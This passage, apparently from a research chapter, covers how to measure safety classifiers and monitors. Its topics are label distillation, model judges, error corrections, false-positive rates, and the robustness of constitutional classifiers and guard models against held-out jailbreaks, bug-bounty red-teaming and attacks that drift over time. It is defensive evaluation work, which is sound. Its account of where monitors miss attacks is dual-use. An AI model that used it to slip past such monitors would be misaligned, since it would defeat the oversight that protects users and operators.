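A labeller that must choose one label will sometimes guess. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, instead asked GPT-3.5 to list every label that might apply. On three tasks, the list included the correct label 14 to 27 percentage points more often than a single answer was correct.

A smaller language model, the student, then learned to choose among the candidates. Its training target initially gave all of an example's candidates equal weight, then gradually shifted towards those the student rated more probable. Training excluded examples where the student predicted a label outside the list, unless the student became very confident in that prediction, which then became the target.

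The table shows accuracy on test examples with correct labels. GPT-3.5's own accuracy is with a few worked examples in its prompt.

| Task | GPT-3.5 itself | Student, single labels | Student, all possible labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 77.2% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| Medical abstracts | 63.4% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 95.4% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
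| AG News (news topics) | 88.1% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| RCT (sentences from medical trials) | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 84.5% |
| Banking (customer requests) | 68.9% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 93.3% |

The student beat GPT-3.5 on every task, even with single labels, so a student can outperform its labeller without being larger. Using candidate lists instead of single labels raised the share of the performance gap recovered from 18% to 51% on TREC and from 14% to 29% on the banking task, where a 17-point gap remains.

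Xia and colleagues also prove that candidate lists tolerate more label errors than single labels do, but they assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. A student can often overcome such random errors even from single labels. But a labeller that confidently misreads a policy will leave the right label off its list.

The method is also less useful for a classifier with only two labels. A list with both "harmful" and "harmless" contains no information, so the student would train on its own guess. Candidate lists are more promising for classifiers that sort texts into several kinds of harm.

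### What to measure on a safety task

To find out whether a student improves on its labeller, a team has to measure the accuracy of three models against careful human judgement of the same test texts: the labeller, the student trained on its labels, and the same student trained on human labels. The cyberbullying experiment of Kazemi and colleagues provides all three measurements. The classifier trained on Llama 3.3's labels was slightly less accurate than Llama, and the performance gap recovered is about −120%. That number means little, though, because the classifier trained on human labels got only about five more test messages right than Llama. A useful test needs a student that would clearly beat the labeller if it were trained on correct labels.

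The team should then repeat the measurement with, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the labeller's labels, and record the share of the labeller's mistakes that the student repeats. If the share falls as labels are added, the student is overcoming the errors, and more labels are worth buying. If it rises, the student is learning the errors, and the team should stop training earlier or correct the labels. If the share is high even with the fewest labels, the two models probably had these mistakes in common before training, and the team can check this by switching to a labeller from another model family.

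Measuring the share of the labeller's mistakes that the student repeats takes more human labels than an ordinary accuracy test. If the labeller is wrong on 5% of texts, 1,000 human-labelled texts include only about 50 of its mistakes, so the estimated share is uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way.

Choosing between a few labellers may take fewer human labels. For linear students, Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many labellers the team compares and how much the resulting students differ, not on how many features the student has. A team choosing between three labellers for a probe with 100,000 weights therefore has only two differences to estimate.

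## What can be measured when the test labels also come from a model?

Careful human labels are expensive, so teams often have a model, called a judge, label the test examples too. If the same judge labelled the training data, a good test score shows only that the classifier has learned to reproduce the judge's labels. A different judge will expose some of the mistakes the classifier copied, but the score still measures agreement with a model. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines treat a judge's labels as the truth or correct them only roughly, for example by combining the answers to several versions of the prompt.

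*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own tests. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 test folders of code, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper's agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, Claude receives a short added instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The flags go to offline review and do not block anything, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude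 flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the model Claude Fable 5 by comparing its flags with those of a stronger classifier, a language model that follows a written prompt. Self-assessment caught 78% of the cases this classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens. The figures are good evidence that self-assessment finds most of what the stronger classifier would find, which is useful for deciding where to run that classifier, since it uses more compute.

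However, the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment catches could be well above or below 78%. Suppose that a sample contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and that the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment then flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the classifier flagged. If the 220 it leaves out are all harmful, and it also misses the 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed, it catches 580 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, or 58%. If it instead leaves out the 200 harmless conversations and only 20 harmful ones, and catches all 200 that the classifier missed, it catches 980, or 98%.

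The true figure is probably towards the low end if the two models share many mistakes. In this example, a perfect detector would agree with only 80% of the classifier's flags, while an exact copy of the classifier would agree with all of them. So once a model is better than its reference, improving it further can lower its score.

The false-positive rate has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. If the stronger classifier's labels also determine which conversations count as harmless, any misuse that self-assessment catches and the stronger classifier misses is counted as a false positive, and the real rate is below 1%.

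### Measuring a very low false-positive rate

A false-positive rate of 1% may be acceptable for offline review, but a classifier that blocks users needs a much lower rate, such as the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for. Even with perfect labels, a team needs thousands of harmless examples to confirm a rate that low.

If a classifier's true false-positive rate is r, the chance that it flags none of 3,000 independent harmless examples is (1 − r)^3000. This chance is 5% when r is about 0.1%, so a test with no flags shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. With 300 examples, the upper limit is about 1%. Anthropic tested a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons on synthetic exchanges, and it flagged none of the harmless ones and caught almost 95% of the harmful ones. The upper limit on its false-positive rate depends on how many harmless exchanges were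 tested.

A classifier whose true rate is below the limit can also easily fail a test with 3,000 examples. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it will flag at least one example 78% of the time. The team then needs a larger test to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

| Harmless examples flagged | Examples needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 12 | 19,400 |

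With 20,000 examples, the same classifier would pass about 79% of the time. The team also has to choose the threshold on examples outside the test set. If it raises the threshold until none of the 3,000 test examples is flagged, the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

Wrong labels make low rates much harder to measure. Suppose that 1% of the "harmless" test examples are in fact harmful. The measured false-positive rate is then

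0.01 × share of these harmful examples flagged + 0.99 × true false-positive rate.

| Share of the mislabelled harmful examples flagged | True false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.90% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.00% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.60% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.10% |

A classifier that catches 90% of harmful texts will have a measured false positive rate of at least 0.9%, even if it never flags a harmless text. Of the three classifiers with the same true rate, the one in the last row has the lowest measured rate, although it misses all the mislabelled texts. A student that has learned to miss the same harmful texts as its labeller would get this result.

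Labelling errors can also lead a team to set the threshold too high. To bring the measured false positive rate on this test set down to 0.1%, the team has to raise the threshold until the classifier misses at least 90% of the harmful examples mislabelled as harmless. If those examples resemble other harmful texts, the classifier will miss most of the others too.

People can correct most of this by reading only the flagged examples, about 30 texts if the measured false-positive rate is 1% on 3,000 examples. Harmful texts among the unflagged examples hardly affect the corrected rate, because they change only the total number of harmless examples, and by no more than 1%. The miss rate is harder to check, because harmful texts that both the judge and the classifier missed are hidden among thousands of ordinary ones.

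### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

For rates that are not so low, a team can combine a large set of model labels with a small set of human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human labels to estimate how far the model labels are off, and then subtract that amount. For a student's error rate, the formula is

estimated error = disagreement with the judge on the large set − (disagreement with the judge on the small set − error on the small set).

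Suppose a judge labels 50,000 texts and the student disagrees with it on 5.5% of them. The judge and a group of people then both label another 1,000 texts from the same source, with the following result.

| | Student right, according to people | Student wrong, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Student agrees with the judge | 910 | 30 |
| Student disagrees with the judge | 20 | 40 |

On this small set, the student disagrees with the judge on 6.0% of texts but is wrong on 7.0%. The judge's labels therefore make the error look one percentage point too low, mostly because the student and the judge share 30 mistakes. The corrected estimate is 5.5% − (6.0% − 7.0%), or 6.5%.

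The 95% interval around this estimate is

± 1.96 × √(V₁/1,000 + V₂/50,000).

V₂ is the variance of the student's disagreement with the judge, scored 1 if they disagree on a text and 0 if they agree. V₁ is the variance of the difference between that score and the student's true error on the same text, so it would be zero if the judge were always right. In the example, V₁ is about 0.050 and V₂ about 0.052, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 human-labelled texts.

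*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version that multiplies both disagreement rates by a weight λ. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and with a well-chosen weight it is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. The best weight in this example is about 0.6.

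| Method | Estimated error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels only | 5.5% | 5.3–5.7% |
| Human labels only | 7.0% | 5.4–8.6% |
| Both, λ = 1 | 6.5% | 5.1–7.9% |
| Both, λ = 0.6 | 6.7% | 5.4–8.0% |

The judge's labels alone give a very narrow interval, but it accounts only for chance variation between texts, not for the judge's mistakes. Adding the judge's 50,000 labels to the human labels with a weight of 0.6 improves precision about as much as 500 more human labels would.

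The method does not require the judge to have any particular level of accuracy. Its basic form does require both sets of texts to come from the same source, because a correction measured on one kind of text may be wrong for another. The judge must also not have learned from the human-labelled texts, or it will make unusually few mistakes on them. In the study of code folders, for example, the 15 human-scored folders had already been used to calibrate the judge, so they could not also provide a fair correction.

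The correction matters most when a team wants to know how common a rare harm is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the share of texts that a judge flags, based on its two error rates. If 2% of conversations are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, it flags 6.7% of all conversations, more than three times the true share. A team that knows both error rates can work backwards to 2%. But if it thinks the judge flags only 4% of harmless conversations, it will get 3.1%. The human-labelled sample therefore has to be large enough to estimate the judge's error rates well.

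### How many human labels a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a model used as a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

When the student and the judge disagree on a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right. If the judge is no more accurate than the student, the student is right in at least half of these disagreements. The team therefore learns little from a disagreement about whether the student has made a mistake, and people have to decide which one is right.

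In the best case, the student and the judge are equally accurate and never make the same mistake. Let ε be the student's error rate, below one half. They then disagree on a share 2ε of texts, and the student is wrong on half of those. Without the judge, the variance in whether the student is wrong is ε(1 − ε). With the judge, no uncertainty remains where the two agree, and a variance of 1/4 remains where they disagree, which averages to 2ε × 1/4 = ε/2 over all texts. The number of human labels needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so the judge reduces it to

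(ε/2) / (ε(1 − ε)) = 1/(2(1 − ε))

of the original number. This is always more than half. For a student that is wrong on 7% of texts, it is 54%.

The next table extends the example to other judges. It assumes an unlimited number of judge labels and the best weight λ.

| Judge's mistakes per 1,000 texts | Mistakes shared with the student | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
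| 70 (as accurate as the student) | 0 | 538 |
| 70 | 30 | 753 |
| 50 | 30 | 651 |
| 10 | 0 | 134 |

Shared mistakes reduce the saving even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. This may be one reason Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice than their theorem allows. Adding more judges helps little if they share mistakes too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of one, three and five votes on choosing the better of two replies. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is an extreme case, because majority voting can't be expected to help a judge that is usually wrong. But the paper also attributes the weak effect of juries to votes that are not independent.

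The last row of the table shows that a much better judge can save far more than half the labels. The theorem therefore need not apply when a strong language model evaluates a small probe. It is more relevant to a student that has surpassed its labeller, or to a new model whose developer has no better model to judge it. It could also become relevant to self-assessment, whose quality improves with each new Claude model while the reference classifier may stay the same.

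The calculation also assumes that the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts and that people label a random sample. Confidence scores that separate the judge's good verdicts from its bad ones could save more labelling, as could having people label mainly the texts on which the student and judge disagree. In the best case above, those texts include all the student's mistakes, so labelling the others would be unnecessary. But the team can't know it is in the best case without also checking many of the texts on which the two agree.

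### When people disagree

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct, but a single person's labels can be noisier than a model's. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of AI systems for which people clearly preferred one system. It measured how many human votes or model verdicts were needed to identify the preferred system in at least 95% of repeated samples. Eight of the pairs required at least 50 human votes, while Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23.

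Unlike the human votes, some judges' verdicts never settled on the right answer for certain pairs. At every sample size tested, Sonnet failed on 6 of the pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. Collecting more votes can average out random differences between people, but it doesn't remove a judge's bias and only makes the judge's wrong answer look more certain.

How much people disagree depends heavily on the material. On the puzzle attacks in *CourtGuard*, the three annotators were unanimous on only 64 of 100 replies. If the other 36 were two-to-one splits between "harmful" and "harmless", two random annotators would disagree on 24 of the 100 replies on average, and one random annotator would differ from the majority on 12. A classifier that differs from the majority on 12% of such replies would therefore agree with it about as often as a typical annotator does.

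The reviewers in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, by contrast, accepted nearly all the labels they checked. Those examples may have been easier, or people may be more likely to accept a label they are shown than to choose the same label themselves. A fair measure of agreement requires annotators to label the texts without seeing the model's labels.

Majority voting reduces the effect of annotators' random mistakes. If a student is wrong on 7% of texts and annotators randomly mislabel 5%, the measured error is about 11%. With three independent annotators, the rate of wrong labels would fall from 5% to 0.7%, and the measured error to about 7.6%. Three votes cost three times as much, so to save money a team might collect them only for texts on which the first annotator disagrees with the judge or the student. That would not correct mistakes that the first annotator, the judge and the student all make.

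Voting does not help when the policy is unclear. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts and scoring the user's request separately from the model's reply. Separate scoring prevents one common source of disagreement, since a harmful request may get a harmless answer. For AI agents that write and run code, they want cybersecurity experts to judge whether the result is dangerous. Ordinary annotators may agree about such code and still be wrong.

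Even an expert may need information that is not in the text. *Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a review of 610 sessions in which its detector had flagged an AI agent's activity as possible misuse. The review confirmed only 21 detections and found that 561 sessions were authorised engineering and security work. The reviewers needed the original requests and evidence of who had permission to do what, because legitimate security work often involves the same steps as an attack.

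## Do the curves hold on real traffic and new attacks?

Wu and Wei measured every point on their curves with test examples made the same way as the training data, and half of those test examples were harmful. In a real service, people write differently from a model told to imitate them, very few requests are harmful, and attackers change their approach when a classifier blocks them.

Unfamiliar wording can raise both the false-positive rate and the miss rate. For instance, Kazemi and colleagues' cyberbullying classifiers did far worse on real messages than on model-written ones.

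When harmful requests are rarer, a smaller share of a classifier's flags are correct, even though its detection and false-positive rates stay the same. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. On a test set that is half harmful, 99.9% of its flags would be correct.

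Finally, attackers don't send a random sample of harmful requests, so a classifier that misses 1% of the attacks in a test set may miss nearly every attempt by someone who has found a gap in it. A curve fitted to a fixed set of attacks can't predict how long finding such a gap will take.

### Refusals on ordinary traffic

Sharma and colleagues' prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Their later classifiers for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That increase is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could be from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

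The prototype's rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the later system's rules covered only chemical weapons and listed many more kinds of harmless content. The narrower topic explains only a small part of the drop in refusals, because the improved method refused just 1.7% of traffic when Sharma and colleagues used it with the prototype's rules.

Refusals also rose much more for some users than for others. On WildChat conversations about chemistry, the later classifiers added 3.4 points to the refusal rate, about nine times the average increase. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, so the benefit of size seems to extend to difficult harmless text.

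A team has to choose a classifier's threshold before seeing how it behaves on the team's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three systems on WildChat, aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1%. On real Claude traffic, the systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%, so the WildChat estimate was the right order of magnitude but 1.4 to 2.8 times too high. Their final system, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier, flagged 0.05% of traffic in a December 2025 trial that ran alongside the live service. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-positive rate was probably no higher than 0.05%.

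### Attacks kept out of training

To test their later system on unfamiliar attacks, Sharma and colleagues disguised ten questions about chemical weapons by combining published techniques, techniques from their own testing, and text changes such as translation. They removed attempts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training. They set aside 5,681 attempts whose techniques and text changes had not been used to alter the training examples, including some entirely new attacks.

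The system blocked 95% of the held-out attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. This is good evidence that the classifiers learned more than a list of known jailbreak techniques. But the held-out attempts cover the same subjects as the training data, and they all use the same ten questions. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the 95% figure is slightly too high.

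The held-out attacks were also less new to the output classifiers, which did better on them than on familiar attacks. A new disguise changes the request, but the reply may look much like those in the training data. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the held-out attacks also made the chatbot's replies worse, and that these odd replies were easier to detect. In a separate check of 10,000 replies to attacks, the output classifier stopped 117 only after harmful information had appeared.

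In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested lower-compute monitors on prompts from human attackers. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 model-written prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised questions, some with unfamiliar disguises, and 2,500 prompts that people had written to attack the system of Sharma and colleagues. The researchers measured the share of harmful prompts caught, averaged over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

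Retraining only the last layer of the largest model worked about as well as a separate classifier with a quarter of that model's running cost. A probe that scored every token matched a separate classifier with about 2% of the large model's running cost. These results suggest that a large model's activations remain useful for detecting attacks absent from the training data.

The same experiment shows that a curve measured on data like the training set can mislead. On such data, the large model with one retrained layer had as high a loss as much smaller classifiers, but it did far better than them on the held-out prompts. A team that chose its monitor by the loss on its own model-written examples would have rejected one of the best options. Part of the mismatch may arise because loss also penalises a classifier for being too confident or not confident enough, while the test measured only how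 well it ranked the prompts.

In later work, Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers who were absent from the training data. It caught more of these attacks than a small fine-tuned classifier did, and almost as many as a classifier about three times that size. They trained the probe on only about a quarter of the available examples because more did not improve it. This is consistent with the probe being near its floor under the label law, but it is a single observation, not a measured curve. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did, which the overall refusal rate would not reveal.

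### Attackers who can try again

A set of existing attacks, even unfamiliar ones, cannot show how attackers would adapt to the classifier, so Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack the prototype directly. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. However, the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it easier to defend than a usable system would be.

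Cunningham and colleagues repeated this kind of test on systems with realistic refusal rates. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts, assuming that weaknesses turn up independently.

| System | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries | 95% interval |
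|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10–32 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1–32 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3–21 |
| Probe, then a fine-tuned classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1–28 |

The newest system has the lowest rate, but the intervals overlap heavily. Even if it were no better than the oldest one, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 queries. The target questions and rewards also changed between tests. The evidence that all four systems are hard to defeat is much stronger than the evidence for their ranking.

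The result also depends on who attacks. Nobody in the reward programme found a method that got the third system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find general methods that worked against it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* therefore states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

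### Ten guard models on new prompts

Public guard models seem to do much worse on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. For the nine models with published results on both sets, accuracy was 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

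These drops partly reflect the different mix of prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that never flagged anything would be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% on the new set, a 31-point drop with no change in its behaviour. The last two columns below correct for this, using the overall accuracy Young reports on harmful and on harmless prompts. They are ranges because Young does not report how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each model judged correctly.

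| Guard model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Harmful public prompts judged correctly | Harmful new prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
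| Nemotron Safety, 8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

For the larger Llama Guard, the drop of 26 points almost disappears. It missed most harmful prompts in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and very large. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, but this doesn't show that it is reliable. It judged 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and let 12.5% through, so over a third of its answers to harmful prompts apparently contained no usable verdict. In about 11% of all its responses, it answered the prompt instead of judging it.

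Young suspects contamination, where the developers' training data included some of the public test prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, because many of them present a request as ordinary business or research. One is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering, and many people would consider it harmless. Young acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these explanations. Testing the guards on new prompts written in the style of the public ones would help, because if contamination is the cause, accuracy should drop on those too.

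The new set is also small. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for accuracy on the 145 prompts, which is larger than the drop for Granite Guardian 3.2. Several types of attack have only ten prompts each. Young wrote the prompts for this study, and they may favour attacks that seemed likely to succeed.

In two families, the smaller model was more accurate over all 1,445 prompts. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, while Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. The Llama Guard result contradicts the size law less than it seems to, because the smaller model mostly flagged more prompts. It judged 64% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 97% for the larger model. If harmful and harmless prompts count equally, the smaller model scores about 61% and the larger about 60%.

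The smaller ShieldGemma keeps a lead of about 5 points after the same correction. However, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the wording of the instructions around the prompt, which is much larger than the gap between the two sizes. On the new prompts alone, the larger ShieldGemma was 2 points ahead, and it also did better in Kang and colleagues' tests. Young's results are therefore weak evidence that size makes guard models worse, but they are one more reason not to expect a larger released model to be better.

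### Attacks change over time

A classifier that works well at launch can get worse even if nobody changes it. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on the first month, using human labels, and tested it on the following nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, an increase that could not have been predicted from an error curve measured in the first month.

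Labelling new examples by hand every week would be expensive, so Piet and colleagues used the current classifier to label each week's new requests, then trained the next version on the accumulated data. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| First month only | 4.2% |
| Weekly retraining with correct labels | 0.3% |
| Weekly retraining with the classifier's own labels | 0.3% |

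The classifier's own labels worked as well as correct ones because the attacks changed slowly. Each version already recognised most of the next week's attacks, so few wrong labels entered the training data. But the classifier would label a completely new kind of attack as harmless, and retraining would reinforce the mistake.

The dataset probably makes self-labelling look easier than it is in a real service. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates, which Piet and colleagues sampled according to their popularity on a website and combined with different harmful requests. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or try to get past it.

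The share of harmful requests matters even more. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the dataset, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, over 99% of the examples the classifier labels harmful are harmful. If only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, about 91% of the examples it labels harmful would be harmless. A team would then need to check the flagged examples before training on them.

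To catch entirely new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests a prompt's effect on a chatbot instead of its wording. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, the detector replaces the request inside it with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the chatbot answers those too. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the retrained classifier, but it caught some new kinds of attack that the classifier missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts.

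### When the monitored model changes

Unlike a separate classifier, a probe takes its input from inside the model it monitors, so changing that model also changes the probe's input. On *Truth*, for example, the scaling laws Wu and Wei fitted to base models overestimated the error for the Qwen2.5 assistant versions by 0.084 on average.

Most of the change seems to be in how many labels a probe needs. For the last-token probe on a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the fitted halfway point falls from about 100 labels for the base model to about 6 for the assistant. The estimate of 6 is uncertain because the smallest training set had 32 labels.

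Refitting the laws to the assistant versions largely solves this problem. Wu and Wei fitted them to the smaller assistants and predicted the next size up, as they had done for base models.

| Predictions within 0.02 of the measured error | Refitted laws | Persistence (no change from the previous size) |
|---|---|---|
| With 100,000 labels | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Whole curves, from 32 to 100,000 labels | 24 of 32 | 13 of 32 |

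The form of the laws therefore seems to carry over to assistants, but the constants do not. The test covers one model family and one kind of probe, and its labels come from a table of facts. A team could repeat it on its own task by training probes on at least three smaller assistants from the same family, then using examples from its own traffic to check the prediction against a larger one.
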